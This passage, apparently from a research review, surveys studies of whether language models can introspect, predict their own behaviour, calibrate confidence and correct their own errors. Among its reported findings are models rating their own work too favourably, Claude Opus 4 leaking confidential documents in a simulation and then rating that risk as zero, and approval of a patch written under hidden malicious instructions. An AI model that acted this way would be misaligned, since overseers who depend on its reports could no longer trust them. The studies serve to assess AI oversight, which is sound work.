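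The predictor also learned the habits of particular models. In the version with only the chosen answer, removing the models' names lowered its accuracy from 78.9% to 76.3%, still above the 74.5% of a predictor trained on one model's record. Its general skill carried over to Phi-3-mini, a model outside the training set, with an AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

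The predictor transferred less well to new questions than to new models. When Xiao and colleagues tested a predictor trained on MMLU on TriviaQA, its AUROC matched that of a predictor trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105 instead of 0.023. Recalibrating it with a map fitted on 5% of the new dataset reduced the ECE to 0.031.

For predicting a model's behavior, having records of its past behavior also matters more than being that model. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models' predictions correlated with their actual behavior at 0.04 when they had only an abstract description of the test, and at 0.19 when they also had their measured history. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when given the same histories. The models were no better at using their own history than at using another model's.

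### Evidence for privileged access

Binder and colleagues found a large self-advantage with the same kind of test, but they asked each model what it would say, not whether it would be right. For example, a model had to predict the second character of its response to a prompt, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options, without writing out any reasoning. They fine-tuned each model, along with other models, on that model's behavior and tested all of them on new tasks.

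Llama 70B predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama with 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. On average, the models were 14.75 points more accurate at predicting themselves than at predicting each other. In the experiment by Xiao and colleagues, which tested predictions of correctness, this advantage was roughly zero. More data would probably not have closed the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

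Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behavior by fine-tuning it on responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. Where the old and new behaviors differed, GPT-4o's self-predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorized facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behavior.

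One proposed explanation for self-prediction is that the model simulates itself, internally computing the start of its response and then reading off the property in question. This would explain why self-prediction failed for properties of longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a movie review the model would write. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises another possibility, that a model predicts itself better than it predicts others because of differences in training data or learning tendencies, without introspecting. The formula for self-advantage doesn't rule this out, because it corrects for differences in general skill but not for how closely a predictor matches its target.

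The advantage does not depend entirely on fine-tuning. Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, gave four tasks to models that had not been fine-tuned for them. The tasks included predicting a later word of their own response and the choice they would make in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted their own behavior better than other models predicted it (p = 0.021).

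In other experiments, researchers ask a model about the causes of its behavior. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on the choices of 100 imaginary characters, each with random preferences. For instance, one character chose between condos and might give high ceilings a weight of −60 and natural light a weight of 35. The training data contained the choices but never the weights. When the researchers asked for the weights, the models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights their choices implied. The original models, asked the same questions, had correlations of 0.10 and −0.01.

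Training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations for the other half to 0.74 and 0.75. It also improved reports about preferences the researchers had not trained into the models. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to train models to give accurate reasons, but they are weak evidence of privileged access. The researchers could calculate the weights by running a regression on the models' choices, so an outside observer with those choices would not have been at a disadvantage. Plunkett and colleagues also leave open whether the models introspected, because training a model to have a preference might also train it to describe that preference.

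*Concept injection* tests a model's reports about an internal state that the text doesn't reveal. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the activations that correspond to a concept, such as text in capital letters, and added them to a Claude model's activations during an unrelated conversation. Lindsey then asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before the concept had appeared in their output, so they could not have inferred it from their own words.

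Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to detecting a mistake. Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", in Claude's response and then asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident, but it accepted the word as intentional when Lindsey injected the concept of bread into its activations from before that response. Claude's judgment therefore depended on its earlier internal state as well as on the text. Lindsey calls these abilities "highly unreliable", but they were strongest in the most capable models tested, so newer models may do better.

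Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether explanations contain information that observers can use. A model made a decision, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explained it. An observer model then predicted the first model's decision about a similar patient, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the observer's errors that the explanation removed:

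gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If an explanation raises an observer's accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%.

The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had made the same decision. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. Across five model families, a model's own explanations were better by 1.7 to 4.3 points, but another model's explanation still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit. Some of the advantage may come from the reasoning text a model writes before it answers, although the Gemma 3 models write no such text and still had an advantage of 1.7 points. Mayne and colleagues also found that 5–15% of explanations misled every observer.

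### What the introspection tests leave open

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that several of these positive results have simpler explanations. They set two conditions for introspection. *Privileged access* requires that nobody could get the answer from the input alone, and *second-order computation* requires the model to represent its own internal state and base its report on that representation.

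Singh and colleagues reexamined an experiment that sorted sentences into two groups by the activations they produced in a model. The model saw examples with their group labels and then had to label new sentences. Earlier work had treated success as evidence that the model could monitor its activations. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the words before the network processes them, and these classifiers matched or exceeded the model's accuracy. In a related version, where the groups had no connection to the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label.

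Classifiers given only the input also did well on a test of conflicting beliefs. The original researchers told models something false, such as that Rome is the capital of France, and asked them to report the internal strength of the true and false beliefs. Llama 3-70B chose the correct category out of three for the strength of the true belief 46% of the time. A classifier given only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", did so 50% of the time.

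The input doesn't show whether a concept was injected, so concept injection experiments need a different objection. Singh and colleagues added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, with few false alarms on ordinary prompts, but they often reported an injected thought after these unusual prompts too. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart when the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a possible answer. They may have detected only that something was odd, without recognizing that their activations had been changed.

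Even a model that passed this harder test might not meet the second-order condition. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the overall size of its activations exceeds a threshold could be right every time without representing itself as altered. Similarly, a model using self-simulation can compute its response and read off the second character without representing that the response is its own. Accuracy alone therefore can't establish second-order computation, and researchers would also need evidence about the mechanism inside the model.

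Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection, and they could not repeat the experiment on the Claude models that Lindsey used. Their second-order condition is also stricter than correcting reports requires, since a reliable warning would help a user even if a simple threshold produced it. The classifiers that saw only the input weaken the case for self-correction more, because an outside observer could use them too.

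Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, found that a change injected into a model's activations can be very easy to locate. They altered OLMo 3 32B's activations on one of nine sentences and asked it which one. In the best setting, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but a linear probe on its activations was right 99.1% of the time. In an untrained network with random weights, the probe reached 37.2%, compared with 11.1% by chance. Success at this task therefore doesn't imply that a model can inspect the rest of its computation, such as the steps that led to a wrong answer.

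Some apparent self-knowledge is inference from output that an outside observer could also read. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) describes an earlier test in which a model reported its sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are. After writing a "crazy" sentence, the model tended to report a high temperature whatever the setting was. Another model could guess the temperature just as well from the same text. Aoki and colleagues also tested whether models can adjust their internal states by having them repeat a fixed sentence while trying to raise a score computed from their activations. Any effects were small and differed between models and datasets.

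### Why access to internal facts may not reveal errors

The results conflict less than they seem to, because some concern what a model will say and others concern whether its answer is correct. A model's answer depends only on the model and its input, but whether the answer is correct also depends on the world. Binder and colleagues point out that a model has no direct access to the world. Once an observer has seen the model's answer, they mainly need to know the correct one, and a more knowledgeable observer is more likely to know it.

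The model may still have private evidence about how it got the answer. For example, a date it retrieved from memory could look identical to one it picked because it was plausible. The work on steering showed that activations can contain a signal of likely success that the model's stated confidence doesn't reflect. It is still unclear how much of that signal an outsider could get elsewhere.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. One probe used the model's own activations as it read the question, and others used different models' activations as they read the same question. On the full test sets, the model's own activations gave no consistent advantage.

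The researchers suspected that this was because two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems, so a sign that one would succeed was usually a good sign for the other. They repeated the comparison using only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage on factual questions, closing about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score, but still gave none on math problems.

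This difference makes sense if the private signal reflects what the model remembers. Which facts a model has retained depends on its own training, whereas the difficulty of a math problem depends mostly on the problem. The advantage on factual questions also grew in the deeper layers, which fits with it coming from fact retrieval. The restricted test may overstate the advantage, because any sign of the outside model's own success predicts the wrong result on these questions. But the outside model had the same handicap in math, where no advantage appeared.

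The advantage that Ashuach and colleagues found also comes from the model's activations and may not appear in its reports, so an external recalibrator with access to the activations could use it too.

Self-knowledge can help more when models report on their behavior, but it may not give them an advantage there either. Binder and colleagues trained models to predict whether Llama 70B would change its answer when a user asked, "Are you sure?" Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026) asked models to predict which considerations their forecasts would depend on, and found that they were at most slightly better at predicting this for their own forecasts than for another model's.

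The most promising result for oversight is in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026). The researchers fine-tuned an observer from an assistant model's own weights to answer verifiable questions about the assistant's behavior. The observer was more accurate than outside models trained on the same data. This comes close to testing whether confessions have an advantage over an outside monitor. It remains unclear whether the observer reads the assistant's internal states or is just a better model of how the assistant behaves. The researchers advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, because the assistant could learn to evade the observer.

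## What happens when a model is asked to check its own answer

A model might find its mistakes by rereading its answer as a careful outsider would, which requires no privileged access. Anyone who can use the model can try this, since it takes only another prompt.

### Early gains that depended on the answer key

Self-Refine, RCI and Reflexion made intrinsic self-correction popular in 2023. In each method, a model answered a question, criticized its answer and then answered again. The reported gains were large. The methods relied on the idea that recognizing an error is easier than avoiding it.

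Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these gains came from using the answer key. The original tests of RCI and Reflexion used the correct answers to decide which of the model's answers to revise. Right answers therefore stayed right, and even replacing each wrong answer with a random guess would have raised the score. Huang and colleagues repeated the tests with and without the answer key.

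| Model and question set | First answer | Revised with the answer key | Revised once without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 38.1% |
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 91.5% |

CommonSenseQA consists of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. Its wrong options often look relevant, and Huang and colleagues suggest that asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it toward one of them. GPT-4 changed its answers less often, but its GSM8K score fell four points in the first round of revision and another 2.5 in the second.

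Self-Refine's gains had a different cause. One of its tasks was to write a text that included every concept on a list, and revision raised the score from 44.0% to 67.0%. But the first prompt explained the task less fully than the revision prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement in the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% on its first attempt, and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

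In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found the same weakness in work on toxic language, where the first prompt often had not asked for a harmless answer. They concluded that no major study had shown that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. Models could usually fix an error when given reliable feedback, but they were poor at producing that feedback themselves.

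A fair test also has to account for the extra computation that checking uses. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 criticize one another's GSM8K answers over two rounds. This took nine responses per question and reached 83.0% accuracy. Taking the most common of nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### When a second look helps

Revision can fix wrong answers and spoil right ones. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, f the chance that the model fixes a wrong answer, and d the chance that it spoils a right one. The change in accuracy is

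gain = (1 − a)f − ad

Checking its own answers raises a model's accuracy only if f/d is greater than a/(1 − a), where a is its initial accuracy, f is the share of wrong answers it fixes, and d is the share of right answers it changes to wrong ones. To improve, f must be more than four times d at 80% accuracy, and more than 19 times d at 95%. For example, if a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, then fixes 30% of its wrong answers and spoils 10% of its right ones, it gains six right answers and loses eight, so its score falls to 78. Using an answer key to prevent changes to right answers hides this problem because it sets d to zero.

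*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) applies the same formula to 29 models with public weights. Two of its results show how much starting accuracy matters.

| | Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K | Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right (a) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| Wrong answers fixed (f) | 35.0% | 35.0% |
| Right answers spoiled (d) | 19.1% | 5.4% |
| Change in accuracy | +25.5 points | −1.1 points |

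BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Both models fixed the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Revision still helped only the smaller model, because it had few right answers to lose. If the smaller model had started at 80% accuracy and revised its answers with the same two rates, its accuracy would have fallen by about eight points.

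Kamoi and colleagues' objection also applies to the large gain. Ma and colleagues measured 82.4% accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, so Zhang's starting figure of 17.4% probably reflects how the first prompt asked for answers rather than what the model can do.

Across all the models, revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, which asks whether a causal claim follows from a set of correlations. Zhang also gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, though a neutral request to double-check lowered it least. Stronger pushes to switch answers increased the number of right answers spoiled by more than the number of wrong answers fixed. But instructions that are too cautious make revision useless. When they treated the first answer as the default, OLMo-3-7B spoiled none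 of its right answers on GSM8K but fixed none of its wrong ones.

An external classifier may help by deciding whether to ask a model to revise its answer. Zhang trained small classifiers on questions with known answers to make this decision from features of the first response, such as its confidence. When Qwen2.5-7B revised every BoolQ answer, its accuracy fell from 80.8% to 72.3%, but when a classifier chose which answers to revise, accuracy rose to 86.0%. On Corr2Cause, however, the classifier for Qwen3-Coder-30B blocked revisions that would have raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%.

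The surviving records don't confirm that Zhang tested every classifier on new questions, so these figures are only suggestive. If they are accurate, some models can correct a useful share of their errors but can't tell when to attempt a correction, and a record of past outcomes can partly compensate for that.

### Larger gains where answers are easy to check

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on tasks that differ in how easy it is to check an answer. In SAT problems, the model must set each variable in a logical formula to true or false so that every clause holds. Finding a solution is hard, but checking one only means going through the clauses. All five models improved on these problems when they revised their answers. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.64% to 93.59% and changed no right answers to wrong ones.

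Results were less consistent on multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a collection of difficult reasoning problems. Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected wrong answers on 12.75% of all the questions and changed correct answers to wrong ones on 13.25%, so its accuracy fell from 35.00% to 34.50%. In the formula, f was about 0.20 and d about 0.38. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 3.75 and 5.75 percentage points on the same questions.

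A model's score can rise after it checks its answers even if it didn't find its errors. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5% to 20.0%, although it changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones and fixed only 17% of its wrong ones. That looks more like answering the question again than checking the first answer, and it helped only because there were so few right answers to lose. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue 98.7% of the time when asked to reconsider, and its score fell.

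Stav and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 rate 23 types of BBEH problem to test whether ease of checking explains the gains from revision. Ratings of how easy an answer is to verify had a rank correlation of 0.65 with the average gain, compared with 0.54 for ratings of how much reasoning a problem requires.

Movie recommendations, which rated low for both ease of checking and reasoning, lost 4.3 points. The largest gain, 16.2 points, came on zebra puzzles, a kind of logic puzzle that rated below average for ease of checking but highest for reasoning. Some of the benefit may therefore come from thinking about the problem for longer. The study doesn't compare revision with a majority vote over the same number of responses, so a vote might have used the extra computation better.

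### Errors that a model can fix but doesn't

When a model leaves an error in its answer, it may lack the knowledge to correct it, or it may have the knowledge and not use it. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by putting the same error in two places. In one version, the error appears in the user's message. In the other, it appears at the start of the model's own response, and the model continues from there. The errors range from "1 + 1 = 3" to real mistakes in long solutions to math problems. Tsui measures the difference as

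blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

For example, if a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is the user's and 28.4% of the time when the error is its own, its blind spot is 1 − 0.284 / 0.80 = 64.5%. The average blind spot for 14 open models without special training in reasoning was also 64.5%. In effect, these models failed to correct almost two-thirds of the errors in their own text that they could correct in a user's.

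Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 56.7% of the time without the word and 90.2% with it, almost as often as the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 (90.8%).

Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In five widely used sets of example responses, the typical response contains no words that might introduce a correction, such as "Wait" or "However". In two large sets of responses from reasoning models, the typical response contains 30 such words in one set and 170 in the other. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two sets reduced its blind spot by 76.0%, and reasoning models have little or no blind spot.

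The model's role in the conversation also affects how it checks an answer. Tsui computed the average difference in activations between the two versions of the test and found that subtracting it made two small models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" barely moved the activations in the direction of this difference, so it seems to work through a different mechanism. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had already reduced overconfidence with a similar change of role, by presenting the model's answer as the user's.

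These results suggest that models have an unused ability to correct these errors. That supports changing the model itself, because a short prompt or a little training may be enough to bring the ability out. However, Tsui planted the errors in the main tests, and the measure counts only those that a model can correct when they come from a user. When Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models corrected only 4.3–10.8% of them. The models may have had the knowledge to catch more, but most natural errors could still come from missing knowledge, which no prompt can supply.

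The three main test sets also contain only responses with errors, so they show that "Wait" raises f but not how it affects d. A model that treats the word as a sign of a mistake might also abandon right answers, as models did when Zhang's prompts pushed them to switch.

### Ratings that rise while the work stays the same

Repeated self-checking can make a model's reports about its work less accurate. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, had models translate Yoruba sentences into English, then list the errors in their translations and revise them for ten rounds. Scores started at 0 for a perfect translation and dropped by one point for each minor error and five for each major error, to a minimum of −25. A revision replaced the previous version only if the model gave it a higher score. The table shows how far, on average, the models' scores exceeded a human rater's.

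| Model | Before revision | After ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 8.06 | 14.6 |
| Gemini | 9.62 | 17.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.6 | 21.9 |

The gap between the models' scores and the human rater's grew because the models raised their scores while the rater found no measurable improvement in the translations. In one example, GPT-4 and the rater both scored the first translation at −11. After two revisions, GPT-4 gave it a perfect 0, but the rater still gave it −11. The revised translations were more fluent on an automatic measure, which may have led the models to overrate them. The models' bias also increased when they rewrote another system's translations in their own style.

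The rule for accepting revisions probably contributes too. If a model's scores contain errors, keeping the highest-scoring version favors versions the model has overrated. Xu and colleagues found that this can happen without any revision. The bias in Llama-2-7B's scores was 8.75 when it scored a single translation, but 20.9 for the translation it chose as the best of 32 by its own score. A system that lets a model keep working until it rates the result good enough therefore tends to stop at an overrated version, and the model's final report on that work will be too favorable.

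These models are several generations old, so the size of the effect may be different today. It is also uncertain because the human scores in the table come from one graduate student who rated a small sample. Larger models seemed to resist the effect better. The bias of Llama-2-70B leveled off after about five rounds, while the bias of the smaller Llama-2 models kept growing. But when the highest-scoring answer is chosen using imperfect scores, its score will tend to be too high, whoever does the scoring. Better models should therefore reduce this part of the problem but not remove it.

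### Asking a model to remove stereotypes

Some of the first encouraging results for self-correction concerned stereotypes. In 2021, Schick and colleagues showed that language models could diagnose some of their own biases, and introduced the term *self-debiasing*. In 2023, Ganguli and colleagues found that a plain instruction to avoid stereotypes could make a model's answers less biased. These studies test whether a model can remove a systematic error on request, though the biases are in its answers rather than in its reports about itself.

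Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, put 15,556 questions about social groups to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In one, a tutor has an African American student and a Caucasian student. One of them is aiming for an A and the other only wants to pass, and the question asks which is hoping for the A. The text doesn't say, so the right answer is "can't be determined." The researchers measured bias as

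bias score = (1 − accuracy) × (2s − 1)

where s is the share of wrong answers that follow the stereotype. The score is 0 if every answer is right or if the wrong answers are evenly split, and 1 if every answer follows the stereotype.

Gallegos and colleagues compared asking a model a plain question with two ways of asking it to debias itself. In one, they had the model explain which answers relied on invalid assumptions before it answered. In the other, they let it answer first and then told it to remove bias from its answer. The values of s in the third column follow from the accuracy and the bias score.

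| Prompt | Accuracy | Wrong answers that follow the stereotype | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 69.8% | 73% | 0.136 |
| Explain invalid assumptions, then answer | 83.8% | 64% | 0.045 |
| Answer, then remove bias | 82.1% | 56% | 0.023 |

Reprompting changed 19.5% of the answers from wrong to right and 4.5% from right to wrong, a much better ratio than Claude Haiku 4.5 achieved on the BBEH multiple-choice questions. In its explanations, the model often identified the problem correctly. For example, it pointed out that the question about the students invites the assumption that race predicts academic ambition.

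However, the test favored self-correction. The second prompt specified what kind of error to remove, which a general request to double-check doesn't do. And because "can't be determined" was always the right answer, the model could improve just by becoming more cautious whenever someone mentioned bias. Testing it on questions where the text does identify the student would show whether it had become too cautious.

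Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, studied how instructions to avoid toxic language affect the activations of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, over repeated rounds of revision. They measured toxicity in the activations with a probe trained to recognize toxic text. The instructions shifted the activations away from toxicity, and the shift leveled off after several rounds. The model's uncertainty also fell, meaning its responses varied less. When the researchers inserted immoral instructions at rounds 2, 5 and 8, the activations immediately moved back toward toxicity, despite the earlier moral instructions.

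The model therefore seems to shift its answer in whatever direction the instruction specifies, and it may not be checking the answer for faults. If so, prompted debiasing depends on someone outside the model knowing the direction of the bias. The fall in uncertainty isn't evidence that the correction worked, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

### A check that does not repeat the original judgment

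Self-correction is most likely to work when checking an answer doesn't rely on the judgment that produced it. A model that guessed part of the solution to a Boolean satisfiability problem can still test each clause, and a failed clause shows that the guess was wrong. But a model rechecking a historical date relies on the same memory that supplied its first answer.

A model can sometimes check its answer more independently by dividing up the task. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of asking a model to name politicians born in New York. The model may include someone born elsewhere, but it can then check each name with a separate question, which is easier than producing the whole list correctly. These checks still rely on the model's memory, so they can't catch a birthplace the model learned wrong.

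Outside tools avoid that limit. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran Reflexion on several models with and without tools. It lowered average accuracy by 11.2 points on HotpotQA and 18.8 on GSM8K without tools, but raised it by 7.2 and 3.4 points with them. Some methods without tools also helped, and Self-Refine improved accuracy on all six sets they tried it on. Its largest gain, however, was on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions, where the models started at 18.6%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

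Xu and colleagues also gave the models feedback from a separate program, which compared each translation with a reference translation. The program identified where the errors were and how serious they were, but not how to fix them. With the errors located, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini were able to repair many of them. Their translations improved over successive rounds, and their scores were less biased than under self-feedback.

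A model can check its answer badly even when the task is easy to verify. Kamoi and colleagues consider writing a sentence with five required words easy to verify. Xu and colleagues gave models about 30 required concepts and asked them to list any that were missing from their texts. GPT-4 left out only a few but had trouble finding them, and its estimate of its own progress rose much faster than its actual coverage. A short program that searched the text for each word would have found every omission.

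## Biases the model does not notice in itself

A model usually checks its own report with the same judgment that produced it. If that judgment is biased, the check tends to have the same bias, and the model confirms a report it should have corrected.

Suppose a report is too high by b, and the check shares a fraction s of that bias. The check is then too high by sb, so comparing the two exposes only

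visible bias = b − sb = (1 − s)b

A model that states 90% and is right 70% of the time has a bias of 20 points. When the model takes a second look, it repeats a share s of that bias. If s is 1, the second look also gives 90%, and the model finds nothing to correct. If s is 0.75, the second look gives 85%, and the model can correct five of the 20 points. An answer key doesn't share the bias, so it exposes all 20. Longer or more careful self-examination helps only as far as it reduces s.

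Repeating the same check doesn't reduce a bias the model doesn't notice in itself. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) gives each wrong answer its own chance α of passing a check. The answer passes k checks with probability αᵏ, so the share of errors that remain is the average of αᵏ over all errors. Suppose a model makes 100 errors. It accepts 40 every time, because they follow from something it firmly believes, and accepts each of the other 60 half the time. After one check, 70 errors remain. After five, about 42 remain, and no number of checks brings the total below 40. If every error had a 70% chance of passing each check independently, only about 17 would remain after five.

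*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) conjectures that a model trained on a verifier's feedback reaches a similar floor, consisting of the errors the verifier can't detect. The floor should be higher when the two models fail in similar ways, but it can also be high when they don't, because a strong model's errors are subtle and a weaker verifier misses them. A second model is therefore not necessarily a better checker, and its score on ready-made errors may not show how well it catches the errors the first model tends to make.

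### Leniency toward its own work

Khullar and colleagues measured how much more leniently models judge an action they have just taken. Ten models rated code patches and tool actions for correctness or risk, mostly on a scale from 0 to 10. In the baseline, the work appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the other two conditions, the model produced the work itself and rated it either in the same turn or in the next one, when a user asked for a rating.

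For code, the researchers could compare the ratings with software test results. When GPT-5 rated its own patches in a fresh conversation, it separated working patches from broken ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. Its AUROC fell to 0.92 when it rated a patch in the turn after writing it, and to 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same turn. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches in these two formats, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the format alone doesn't explain the drop.

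GPT-5's ratings had become more generous mainly for its broken patches, and a fitted map from raw to corrected ratings can't fully repair that. Suppose a model would rate a broken patch 3 and a working one 7 in a fresh conversation, but just after writing them it rates the broken one 8 and the working one 7.5. A map that always gives higher raw ratings higher corrected ratings would still rank the broken patch first. Moving the judgment to a fresh conversation can restore the right order, and it requires no labels.

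In a simulation that gave Claude Opus 4 access to company email, the model sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 in a fresh conversation but 0 after leaking them itself. Large shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. In one coding test, the model was five times as likely to approve a patch it had written under the influence of malicious instructions hidden in the code.

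Giving Claude Sonnet 4 a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce the bias. Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch usually made a difference of less than half a point. The leniency seems to depend on the model having just produced the work, and hardly at all on being told that it did. Several models judged ready-made essays more harshly than in the baseline when the essays were attributed to them, Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points.

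A developer who tests a self-monitor on ready-made examples may therefore see no problem and set the wrong cutoff for real use. But Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, so it is unclear how large the effect is in long sessions where an agent takes many actions.

### More confidence in the same answer

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who the answer is attributed to, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call *ownership bias*. They first measured how much training and the chat format each contribute to a chat model's overconfidence. They compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, using the probabilities each model assigned to the answer options as its confidence. The table gives the ECE for four of the six.

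| Model | Base | Tuned, without chat format | Tuned, with chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Across all six, tuning raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.131, and the chat format raised it by another 0.027. Most of the increase therefore comes from training, and changing the format cannot fully undo it.

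The researchers then placed each of a question's four options in the conversation, either as the model's own answer or as the user's, and asked the model how likely it was to be right. The models' confidence in the same answer was on average 16 to 27 percentage points higher when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the open models' average ECE by 0.098 to 0.261.

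This correction is one of the easiest to apply because it needs no labels and no access to the weights, but it still leaves the models overconfident. Only one of the four options is right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to 198% to 315% when the answers were the model's own, and 135% to 243% when they were the user's.

Three-quarters of the options were wrong, so almost anything that lowers confidence would have improved the expected calibration error (ECE) on this test. The result is more convincing because it also held on questions without listed options, where the average ECE fell by 0.063 to 0.181.

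In this experiment the models had not chosen most of the answers they were judging, so the bias cannot depend on a model recognizing its own work. By contrast, Khullar and colleagues found the largest effects only when the model had produced the work it judged. Confidence in a short answer and leniency toward an action may have different causes, but both judgments improve when the model is not judging in the role of author. Tsui likewise found that models correct errors in a user's text but leave the same errors in their own.

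### What a fresh conversation leaves in place

A model keeps the same beliefs in a fresh conversation, even though it no longer sees its earlier turn. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six small models that can read images. The models answered questions about medical scans, then judged in a fresh conversation whether each answer was correct. On average, they accepted 71.0% of the wrong answers.

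Some of that could be a general tendency to approve. The researchers therefore had each model judge wrong answers from all six models, without saying which model had written them, and adjusted for how permissive each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six still favored their own errors, with odds of accepting them 2.32 to 8.53 times as high as for other models' errors. A model that accepts half of comparable errors from other models would therefore accept 70% to 90% of its own.

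Even when the models worked through a question again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or made a compatible one 79.0% of the time. Over five rounds of checking and revising, they corrected only 1.5–5.9% of their wrong answers, depending on the question set.

A narrower check worked better. When a model's second answer differed from its first, the researchers had the model turn the disagreement into a neutral question about the image, such as which side a shadow is on. The model answered this question in a new conversation that showed neither of its earlier answers, and a fixed rule then determined whether the observation supported the first answer. This check caught 23.9% of the errors the models had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the correct answers. A fuller version, MirageCheck, reduced the share of accepted errors by 14.6 percentage points more than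 the best method that only hid the answer.

MirageCheck uses the same model for every step, so a model can produce useful evidence against itself if the question is narrow enough that its original mistake doesn't determine the answer. But the check starts from a disagreement, so it can do little when the model repeats its error. These models were also small, and the task was hard. In a related test, the models accepted errors at a rate 22 to 34 points lower on general images.

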